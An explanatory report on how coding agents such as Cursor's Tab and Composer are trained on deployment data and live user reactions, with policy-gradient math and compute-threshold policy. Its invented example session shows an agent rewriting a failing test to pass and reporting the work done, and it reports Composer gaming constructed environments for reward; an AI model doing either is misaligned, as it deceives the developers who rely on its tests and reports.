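# Training coding agents on their users: deployment data, online reinforcement learning and compute limits

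## What users of coding agents leave behind, and how a model can learn from it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until it has done what the user asked. Code completion, an older and simpler tool, suggests the next piece of code as the user types. A company that runs either one can record what users requested, what the model produced and what users did with it. These records are deployment data, and several companies now train later versions of their models on them. The best documented case is Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired the company.

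Companies keep most of their records private, but two public collections give a fair idea of what such records contain. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent on public projects, with about 119 log entries per session. The entries include prompts, the model's intermediate reasoning, its tool calls (such as file edits) and the amount of text it processed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to logging, and links them to the code each developer finally committed, meaning saved to the project's permanent history. Neither collection covers work on private code.

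### One session, step by step

A user signal is a user action that a company treats as a judgement of the agent's output. In the invented session below, a developer runs a booking website whose customers cannot log in if they type their email address with a capital letter.

| Step | What happens | User signal |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer asks the agent to make login ignore capital letters in email addresses. | None yet |
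| File reads | The agent searches the project and reads the login code and its tests. | None |
| Edit | The agent changes the login code so that it puts the typed address into lower case before looking it up. | None yet |
| Failed test | The agent runs the tests. One fails, because an address in the test database contains a capital letter. | None; this verdict comes from the computer |
| Second edit | The agent rewrites the test so that it passes, and reports that the work is done. | None yet |
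| Correction | The developer tells the agent to restore the test and convert the stored addresses too. The agent does both, and the tests pass. | Correction |
| Commit | The developer deletes a comment that the agent added and commits the rest. | Deletion of the comment, acceptance of the rest |

Most of this log is the agent's own activity. The developer's judgement comes to one sentence, one deletion and one commit. The failed test needed no user at all, and if the tests had been the only judge, the second edit would have earned full marks. It took a person to notice that the agent had changed the test to suit the code. (A less careful developer would have committed at that point, and the log would then contain an acceptance.)

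Such signals are common in real sessions. Baumann and colleagues had a language model label every prompt, sorting pushback into corrections, rejections and reports that something still fails. Users pushed back in about 46% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the agent's response) and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. About 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into a commit, and users deleted about 30%.

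These signals can be hard to interpret. In roughly 5 to 8% of sessions, the user changed the goal midway, so a correction in those sessions is poor evidence about the quality of the earlier work. The most common specific request, at 18% of prompts, was for help understanding existing code, which produces no edit for the user to keep or delete. In a quarter of sessions, the human wrote all the committed code. In many of those sessions, the company has little evidence besides the tone and content of the user's next message.

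### How training changes a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Together they determine the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training changes the weights, and developers usually do it in stages.

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The developer trains the model to predict each next token in a very large amount of text, adjusting the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model has broad knowledge of language and code but does not reliably do what a user asks. Some companies skip most of this work by continuing to pretrain somebody else's base model on a narrower mix of text, such as code.

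Supervised fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic on far fewer and more carefully chosen examples, each consisting of a request $x$ and a good answer $y$. Training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_t$ for the answer's token number $t$. In words, the model should give high probability to each token of the good answer, given the request and the answer so far. Somebody has to supply that answer for every example.

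Reinforcement learning can do without a written answer, because it needs only a score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the central calculation to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action $a$ in each situation $s$. The term with $\nabla$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. $\Psi$ depends on the reward, the number that the developer gives to the action. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Developers often subtract an average from the reward first, so that an action counts as good only if it did better than the model typically does in that situation. In the session above, the action could be the second edit,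 and the situation would be everything in the log before it. If the developer's correction counted as a reward of −1, the update would make the model slightly less likely to rewrite a failing test in similar circumstances.

The formula assumes that the actions came from the current model. After one update, the model is slightly different from the one that produced the old sessions. Engineers can compensate by weighting each old action by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, but if the two models differ a lot, that ratio can produce updates large enough to damage the model. Developers therefore want on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model they are training.

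Most reinforcement learning for coding agents takes place in simulation. Developers build a copy of a working environment, set the agent a constructed task and let a test or some other program compute the reward. They can run the same task many times and score each attempt against the average of the others, whereas a live user normally asks once and sees one attempt. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulation has worked very well for Composer, Cursor's agent model. They find it weaker at reproducing the user, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it.

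Online reinforcement learning instead takes its reward from the reactions of live users, in repeated rounds that each use the current model. This avoids having to model the user, but the reward is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues say they need large batches of data to make progress at all. A middle way is to build simulated users from real sessions. Baumann and colleagues list two benchmarks that do this with their data, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, though simulated users introduce their own errors.

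### Three uses of the same record

A company can use deployment data to measure its product and decide what to build, without training any model on it. In an A/B test, for instance, it gives some users one version and the rest another, then compares how often users keep the agent's edits. Even this use can affect the next model indirectly, because staff may write simulated tasks based on the failures they found.

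Supervised training on stored sessions goes further and treats the user's finished code as the right answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a code completion tool at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. When a completion is requested, the software records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks changes between the two. Once the user moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, the software takes whatever is there as the suggestion the model should have made. A second language model trims this to a single logical step, and filters remove faulty code, passwords and personal data. Over five months of work on this pipeline, the share of suggestions users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

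The main training set held only 50,000 examples. The tool had over 10,000 daily users making 273 requests each, or at least 2.7 million a day, so the number of examples was less than 2% of the number of requests in one day. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the user's final code may be a quick workaround and a poor example to copy.

The third use is online reinforcement learning. Cursor trains each new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, on users' reactions to the previous one, and can release one as often as every five hours. Users do not have to write the right answer, because a deletion or an annoyed message is enough to push the model away from what it did. These reactions are less informative than corrections because they do not contain the correct code, which is part of Dong and colleagues' case for training on corrections. A reaction to one checkpoint may also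 be of little use a few days later, whereas a developer can train any later model on Tencent's corrected code.

Public debate often groups these uses together as "training on user data", and company announcements do not always distinguish them. GitHub said that from 24 April 2026 it would use interaction data from individual Copilot subscribers to "train and improve" its models unless they opted out. The data it may collect includes prompts, outputs that the user accepted or modified, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. All of this would work equally well for an A/B test, a supervised dataset or a reward. The difference is large for a worried user, because supervised training can teach a model to reproduce the user's own code and an A/B test cannot. It also matters to competitors, who could in principle buy stored sessions, but old sessions contain no reactions to a newly released model.

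### Counting the operations

The uses also differ in how much computation they need. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations required to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb, both of which go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), give rough totals for a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $D$ tokens:

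- training on the text takes about $6 \times N \times D$ operations;
- generating the text takes about $2 \times N \times D$ operations.

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on the parameters and on the inputs to each layer. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open coding model, explains that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it involves two sets of calculations instead of one. That adds about four operations per parameter for every token, for a total of about six.

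Both rules leave out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. This work is negligible for short texts, but coding agents often process long ones. The fuller formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* implies that, for a model with an internal width of 8,192 (a plausible figure for a large one), this work equals all the other computation combined once the text reaches about 100,000 tokens. The simple rules can therefore be too low by a factor of two for long sessions.

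At Tencent, Dong and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of code, which took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If each of the 50,000 user examples ran to 1,000 tokens (a guess), one pass over them took about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or a ten-thousandth as much. Training on a token from a user who has just fixed a bug takes the same compute as training on a token from a random web page, and the user's own effort adds none.

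This matters because of compute limits, which are rules that ban a model or add duties for its developer once its training compute passes a set number. Regulators would prefer to measure danger directly, but nobody can do that reliably before a model exists. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter. It tends to rise with capability and therefore with risk, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. A compute limit also spares small developers, who cannot afford that much computation. The EU's AI Act uses a limit in roughly this way, adding duties above $10^{25}$ FLOP. However, a fixed limit catches more models every year, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 will have passed the EU's by the end of 2028.

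Some safety proposals would set a limit that stops development outright. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for an international ability to pause AI and accepts compute as an indirect but practical proxy for catastrophic risk. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight international proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds for their bans, ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP.

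Heim and Koessler themselves call compute an imperfect proxy. They cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can have the same effect as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as many operations as pretraining. They still advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because the rest was so small. They were writing in 2024, and the 1% figure may well be out of date for coding agents, because Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning as one of the model's two training phases.

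Dong and colleagues expect a user base to supply a growing stream of training signal, as better models attract more users, whose corrections improve the models again and shut out competitors. A sceptic can reply that capability comes mostly from base models and simulated tasks, and can point to Composer 2 as an example. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) describes how the model started from the open model Kimi K2.5 and then went through reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the real Cursor environment. Others argue that a compute limit covers learning from users whatever its value, because every update to the parameters takes computation. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count any computation that contributes directly to such an update.

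## How Cursor trains its models on live users

Cursor has published accounts of two systems that learn from live users. One, from September 2025, trains Tab, the company's code completion tool. The other, from March 2026, trains the agent model Composer. Both use online reinforcement learning with a cycle of a few hours. (The product took the name Grok Build on 30 November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but both accounts use the old one.)

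### Tab: when to show a suggestion

Tab predicts a programmer's next change and, if it is confident enough, shows it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with the Tab key. The model runs every time somebody types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports over 400 million requests a day, or about 4,600 a second.

Cursor wanted to show fewer bad suggestions, which distract people from their work. A more capable model would only partly solve this, because the code so far often does not determine what its author will do next, and in those cases it is best to suggest nothing.

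An older solution is a separate filter. Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot used one, which calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, the characters just before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If the score was below 0.15, Copilot displayed nothing. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

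Cursor considered this kind of filter workable, but it uses only 11 inputs, whereas the Tab model has already processed the surrounding code in far more detail. Cursor therefore trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions that users would probably reject.

In the simplified version that they describe, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. One acceptance therefore makes up for exactly three rejections. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

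$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

For $p = 0.4$ this comes to 0.15. (Out of 100 such suggestions, the 40 accepted ones earn 30 points and the 60 rejected ones lose 15.) For $p = 0.2$ it comes to −0.05, which is worse than the 0 for showing nothing. A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The overall accept rate will then be higher than 25%, because every suggestion shown is above that threshold.

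The same method works for any threshold $c$, with a reward of $1-c$ for an accepted suggestion and $-c$ for a rejected one. Copilot's 15% threshold would give rewards of 0.85 and −0.15. The company still has to choose the threshold, which means deciding how many interruptions to accept for each good suggestion.

The reward Cursor actually used is more complicated. It depends on the size of the suggestion, and it accounts for Tab jumping to another place in the code and making further suggestions there. Size matters because the simple reward is the same for a closing bracket as for ten correct lines. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same problem with Copilot. Copilot's developers first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. They now also count how many accepted characters stay in the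 code.

### The policy gradient theorem

To raise the average reward, Cursor needs to know how that average would change if it nudged each of the model's parameters. It cannot calculate this directly, because the answer depends on how people would react to suggestions that they have never seen. The policy gradient theorem replaces it with something that a company can measure:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

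Here $J(\theta)$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the action (a particular suggestion, or none) and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. The part in brackets is the update described earlier, which makes an action more or less likely depending on its reward. The average of this update over the model's own actions points in the direction that raises the average reward fastest.

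The proof is short for a single decision. In state $s$, the average reward is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)$. A person's reaction to a given suggestion does not depend on the parameters $\theta$, so changing $\theta$ changes only the probabilities, and the gradient is $\sum_a R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta$, each term is weighted by the probability of its action, so the gradient is the average of $R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over the actions the model takes.

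Cursor can obtain every term inside that average. Its logs contain the states and actions, standard software such as PyTorch calculates the gradient of the log-probability, and the reward depends on whether the user pressed Tab.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that there is only one possible suggestion, the model shows it with probability $q$, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of showing it. The theorem then gives a gradient of $q(1-q)(p-0.25)$. If the model shows the suggestion half the time, the gradient is 0.0375 for $p = 0.4$ and −0.0125 for $p = 0.2$, so training makes the suggestion more frequent in the first case and rarer in the second. If $q$ is close to zero, so is the gradient, because users almost never see the suggestion. Their reactions can then hardly make it more frequent again, even if they would now like it. The method therefore needs some randomness in what the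 model shows.

Because the average runs over the current model's own actions, Cursor needs on-policy data. Users haven't yet accepted or rejected the new suggestions an updated model would make, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint and collect their responses before it can take the next training step. Jackson and colleagues report that this takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. At Tab's average rate, users make about 25 to 33 million requests in each 1.5-to-2-hour period. They write that most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label outputs, and release a model every few months.

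### What Tab gained

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), with fewer interruptions.

Cursor did not publish the accept rate itself. If the old model's rate was 30%, users accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. The new model would show 790 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept about 303 and reject about 487. Rejected suggestions would therefore fall by 30%. For any starting rate between 20% and 40%, they would fall by 27% to 36%.

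This is a good result for a method meant to teach restraint. A crude filter that removed a fifth of all suggestions would also remove some that users wanted. With Tab, the number of wanted suggestions did not fall overall, so either it was very good at identifying bad suggestions or it also improved some of those that remained. The figures do not separate these two effects, and neither is evidence that the model became much better at writing code.

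It is less clear that the gain required live training. The idea of treating autocomplete as a reinforcement learning problem is older than Tab, and an early test was discouraging. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, studied ordinary typing, such as messages, with a small language model that proposed words and a second model that decided whether to show them. Their reward measured the time saved:

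| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | $0$ |
| User accepts a suggestion of $L$ characters | $(1-\alpha)L - \beta$ |
| User ignores it | $-\alpha L - \beta$ |

Here $\alpha$ is the time it takes to read one character and $\beta$ is the time it takes to move one's eyes to the suggestion, both as fractions of the time it takes to write a character. With $L = 1$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, this becomes Tab's simplified reward. Showing a suggestion saves time on average if $p > \alpha + \beta/L$. With the initial estimates of $\alpha \approx 0.08$ and $\beta \approx 0.12$, the threshold for a five-letter word is only about 10%.

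Chitnis and colleagues hoped that reinforcement learning would also teach the system to wait when one more letter would make the intended word clear. After "th", for instance, the word could be "this" or "they". They used a simplified model to work out when a system that looks ahead would wait but a short-sighted one would guess. For these two words, that happens only if $\alpha$ is between about 0.29 and 0.44, far above their estimate. Simulations with an idealised user, who made no typos and accepted every correct suggestion, also showed no clear advantage for reinforcement learning. The best of three reinforcement learning algorithms scored 9.37, and a simple rule that showed any word with a probability above 0.3 scored 9.27, a difference within the margin of error.

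They then had nine people type 42 sentences with and without suggestions. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, regardless of length. Because these delays were so short, the fastest policy in simulation was to show the top suggestion every time. But earlier research had found that people dislike constant suggestions, so they must care about more than typing speed. Cursor avoids having to assign a penalty to each distraction by setting a target for acceptance and relying on users' choices. The comparison with the simple threshold is still a reason for caution about Tab, although Chitnis and colleagues trained only the system that chose among suggestions, while Cursor trained the model that writes them.

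More recent evidence comes from GitHub, which has a rival feature called next edit suggestions. Its developers first trained a model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. That model was overcautious and did worse than an ordinary language model, because pull requests don't record the intermediate edits. The developers then recorded editing sessions by employees who volunteered and used them for supervised fine-tuning. Later they added reinforcement learning, in which a large reasoning model grades each suggestion against written criteria. The developers revise these criteria as they find new kinds of unhelpful edits.

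At the end of this process, GitHub tries its most promising candidates on a small share of real requests and releases one only if the results are good enough. Between its May and November 2025 releases, it tested nearly thirty models and rejected them all. The last column below is the product of the two published changes, on the assumption that GitHub, like Cursor, calculates acceptance per suggestion shown.

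| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The results of GitHub's May and November releases look very much like Tab's. GitHub achieved them without using live reactions as a reward, so online reinforcement learning is at most one way to get such results. It may well be faster or cheaper, but the companies' figures can't show this because each company compares its new model only with its own previous one.

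An open reproduction of Tab's method does not settle the question either. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the developers of RLinf, an open training framework, connected it to Continue, an open-source coding assistant. They changed the Continue plugin to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user types something else or does nothing for ten seconds. They used a simplified form of PPO, a common policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. They could not use GRPO, which scores several answers to the same request against each other, because a live user sees only one answer.

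However, RLinf did not have enough users to train on, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, stood in for them and scored each completion from 0 to 10. The developers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 3,000 Python examples and tested it on 1,000 others. Its average score rose from 4.53 to 6.90, higher than the 6.55 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This is a large gain from little data, but DeepSeek-V3.1 also scored the test, so the small model may have learned to write what DeepSeek-V3.1 rates highly. The project confirms that developers outside Cursor can build this kind of training system, but it has no results yet on learning from people.

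### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Composer is a harder case than Tab. A session can include dozens of actions, and the user may react to all of them with a single message. Jackson and colleagues call their method "real-time RL" and describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions. Software in the editor records what they do, usually within an hour of Composer's edit.
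2. Programs on Cursor's servers convert these reactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The account is least specific about step 2. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about an output. Some of the reward comes from the edits themselves, but Cursor has not published the formula, and Cassano did not answer a question about the reward signal used to train Composer 2.

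The tests in step 4 are meant to catch updates that make Composer worse. According to Cursor, CursorBench consists of ambiguous, multi-file tasks from real Cursor sessions. The research group Epoch AI says these include finding bugs, restructuring code, planning and code review. An update can pass without improving Composer, so although Cursor releases several checkpoints a day, the model may not improve that often.

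As with Tab, the short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues add that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if users like shorter explanations, their reactions to a long-winded checkpoint will favour brevity. Training on those reactions for too long may make the model terse, and users can't object until they have seen a terse checkpoint.

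Cursor's main argument for training on live users is that users are hard to simulate. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model can also sometimes detect that it is in a constructed environment, and that it then tries out tricks that earn a higher reward there. Live sessions have the advantage of being the situation Cursor wants to train the model for, but training on them is much less efficient.

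Cursor's live training is fully on-policy, so it takes very large steps and leaves the chips idle for long periods while users produce the next batch of data. In simulated training, developers can keep generating sessions while the weights are changing, and accept that some of the data will be slightly out of date. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer 2, estimated in the same interview that this lowers the quality of the updates by a few percent, but that the benefit outweighs the loss because the alternative leaves half of the chips idle.

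A live user also provides only one attempt per task, whereas simulation can supply 16 or 128 to compare. Suppose the model succeeds at an easy task 90% of the time and at a hard one 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Compared with the average for its own task, a success is worth 0.1 on the easy task and 0.9 on the hard one, which is sensible because the hard success is more instructive. With one attempt per task, the developer may have only the overall average of 0.5 to compare with. Both successes are then worth 0.5, and the update partly reflects which tasks users happened to bring. Larger batches average this out, which helps explain why Jackson and colleagues need them.

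Live training also requires a model that is already useful, because people will not use a bad agent and so will not produce the reactions that could improve it. A strange experiment can also waste a customer's time, whereas in simulation it would waste only a little computing time. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation, and trains on live users only when the model is good enough to release. Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano replied that he hoped it would one day be a larger part of training.

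### The A/B test and its gaps

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. Jackson and colleagues report three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor does not report sample sizes, error bars, starting values, how long the test ran or how many checkpoints the gains took. It also does not explain how long an edit has to survive to count as persistent, or how it determines that a message expresses dissatisfaction.

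The missing error bars are probably the smallest of these problems. Suppose 60% of edits persisted before, close to the share of agent-written code that survived in the public sessions studied by Baumann and colleagues. If the figures are relative changes, persistence rose to about 61.4%, or about 14 more edits per thousand. If edits are independent, a difference of that size would be significant at the usual 95% level with around 10,000 edits per group, which is very few for a company that handles billions of tokens in five hours. The effect is therefore likely to be real, though small.

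The cause of the improvement is less clear. Composer also became 10% faster, and users may complain less when answers arrive sooner. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the speedup came from changes to the servers or from training, which could have taught the model to reach an answer in fewer steps. The measures also closely resemble what the reward seems to contain, so the test shows that training changed the user reactions it targeted. An independent measure, such as the number of bugs found a month later, would be better evidence of code quality.

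These gains are much smaller than Tab's 28%, although the measures differ too much for a strict comparison. One reason may be that Tab could raise its accept rate by withholding suggestions that users would probably reject. An agent can't as easily avoid acting on a request, although Composer did for a while, when it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Feedback on Tab is also more precise, because users accept or ignore each suggestion separately.

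This difference will probably grow as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer, but they expect it to be clearer because the user will be judging finished work. Cassano said that Cursor would also have to lengthen the cycle again later, though it was shortening it for now while the team looked for stable training settings. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Live data is well suited to these versions because it comes from the people they are meant to serve.

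### Since March 2026

Cursor's later announcements contain little about live training. In May, *Introducing Composer 2.5* described a different way to deal with vague feedback. If the model calls a nonexistent tool during a session with hundreds of other calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to have those probabilities without the hint. Cursor also used this technique on coding style and communication, which one might expect users' reactions to improve. The announcement does not mention real-time RL.

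The same is true of later models from SpaceXAI, the AI business of Cursor's new owner. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes Grok 4.5 as the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. Grok 4.6 followed in August, and *Introducing Grok 4.6* (SpaceXAI, 2026) lists model-generated data, engineering data, supervised fine-tuning and a wide range of reinforcement learning tasks as parts of its training. Neither announcement rules out live training, since launch posts mostly cover work done before the launch and real-time RL needs a model that is already in use. But the A/B test on Composer 1.5 remains the only result that Cursor has published for an agent trained with real-time RL.

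The experience of Cognition, a rival that makes the Devin agent, suggests why a company might still want live reactions. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition increased the computing power available for reinforcement learning a hundredfold. An early checkpoint of its SWE-1.6 model scored 11% higher than the previous model on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, but it also tended to overthink and to check its own work too often. A benchmark that checks only whether the final code is correct will not penalise either habit, but a user waiting for an answer probably will.

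## The case that a user base is a growing input rivals cannot buy

Cursor's A/B test on Composer found improvements of only 2 to 3% in users' reactions. Somebody who sees a user base as a lasting advantage can accept this, because the argument is about small gains that add up over many rounds while competitors lack the data to match them. It has five premises:

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
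| Using a coding agent produces signals about the quality of its work. | Empirical and well supported. In the public sessions described earlier, users pushed back in nearly half of all turns. |
| Training on those signals improves the model. | Empirical. The published gains for agents are small. |
| A better model attracts more users, who also give it harder tasks. | Empirical, but about customers rather than models. |
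| Competitors cannot scrape, buy or simulate the records of that use. | Empirical as far as simulation goes. Whether they can buy the records depends on contracts and price. |
| The improvement needs no larger training run. | Partly arithmetic, since a small dataset takes little compute. Whether small runs can keep improving a model is empirical. |

If all five are true, a company with more users than its competitors will pull further ahead, even if they have equally good researchers and just as many chips.

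The effects also have to be large enough in combination. Suppose that 1% more use makes a model $b$% better, and that a 1% better model attracts $a$% more use. If the company improves its model by 1% in some other way, the extra use brings a further $ab$%, which brings another $(ab)^2$%, and so on. As long as $ab$ is below 1, the total improvement is

$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-ab}$$

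With the invented values $a = 2$ and $b = 0.1$, this comes to 1.25%. Users then add a quarter to whatever lead the company gained elsewhere, and the lead stops growing. It would keep growing by itself only if $ab$ were at least 1. For $b = 0.1$, a 1% better model would have to attract at least 10% more use. That could happen if developers switch tools readily, but then a competitor with a better base model could take the users just as quickly.

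### Why the data might be hard to replace

The best-known argument for learning from use comes from two reinforcement learning researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect developers to run out soon of human-written data in mathematics, coding and science that can still improve a strong model. Agents will then have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Developers can also generate artificial data, but Silver and Sutton think "any static procedure" for this will soon produce data that is too easy for the agent. Data from users avoids this problem if they bring harder tasks as the agent improves.

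Silver and Sutton also distinguish rewards based on an expert's advance judgment from grounded rewards, which are based on results. An expert who reads a cake recipe and approves it is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and says it was good is reporting a result. Silver and Sutton argue that judging in advance limits the agent, because it can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. User signals in coding include both kinds. A developer who reports that customers still can't log in is describing a result, but accepting an edit after a quick look is closer to judging in advance.

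However, their essay gives much less support to the idea that a user base keeps competitors out. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that needed no users. It learned from around 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a little human feedback could set the goal for a large amount of autonomous learning, in which case a company might need some users but not millions.

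Dong and colleagues, who built Tencent's completion tool, expect base models to become more alike, so that companies compete on unusual, project-specific requirements that are "entirely absent from internet corpora". Most professional problem-solving happens in private code and internal discussions, and a company can observe it only if people use its product there. Dong and colleagues call the ability to learn from such data "the primary barrier to entry for competitors" and suggest that it may one day contribute more to a model than pretraining does. Their experiment showed that users' corrections improved one company's tool, but it did not include a competitor. Such a barrier would also hinder newcomers more than established rivals, whose own customers have private code too.

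Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, made a similar claim on 10 October 2026, when the host of an event called X Takeover asked him why he had bought Cursor. The fullest account is a Chinese-language article from 华尔街见闻, *马斯克亲口承认：全球只有3家拥有足够数据，自己不在其中* (2026). By that account, Musk answered that anyone who wants to build a decent superintelligence has to solve coding, and that as far as he knew only OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor had enough coding data, though Google might count as half. He had an obvious interest in saying so, having completed the purchase two months earlier. His claim also implies a threshold. If one exists, a company that has reached it gains less from more data, so its lead need not keep growing.

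Musk named talent, computing power and a good corporate sales team as the other ingredients. He also described a problem with simulated training that he had found in records of Grok's reinforcement learning. Some tasks were faulty, so the system marked correct answers as wrong, and the model then tried one answer after another. Users can notice when a task makes no sense, although they make mistakes too.

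Competitors may also be able to get around the barrier through distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, which would give them some of the benefit of that model's user data without access to any sessions. According to an analysis cited by 华尔街见闻, Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI, SpaceX's AI business, had trained Grok on OpenAI's outputs.

### Who has such users

The companies publish different measures of use, so the table below gives only a rough idea of who has a large stream of sessions. The figure for OpenAI's Codex comes from *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), and seems to include people who use OpenAI's agent for other office work. For Anthropic's Claude Code, DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) gives revenue estimates by the data tracker TickerTrends. The Cursor figures come from AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium*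 and 宋's *马斯克的猎物，Cursor的宿命* (2026), an article on SpaceX's purchase of Cursor.

| Product | Scale of use in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Codex | About 20 million weekly users (August) |
| Claude Code | About $15.1 billion in annualised revenue (August) |
| Cursor | Over 4 million active developers; about 150 million lines of code a day for businesses; customers in 67% of Fortune 500 companies |

Musk's list omits GitHub's Copilot, which belongs on any such list. A company's user count overstates how much data it can train on, because some users can opt out, as GitHub's individual subscribers can, and because the use of business customers' data is disputed.

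The number of users also matters less than what they do. SpaceX reported in its *S-1/A* prospectus that 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features by the end of March 2026. That is nearly thirty times Cursor's 4 million developers, yet Musk did not count his own company among those with enough coding data. People who ask a chatbot about the news leave no record of how to restructure a large codebase. By contrast, in an Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude did about 80% of the execution, according to DoNews' brief *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026).

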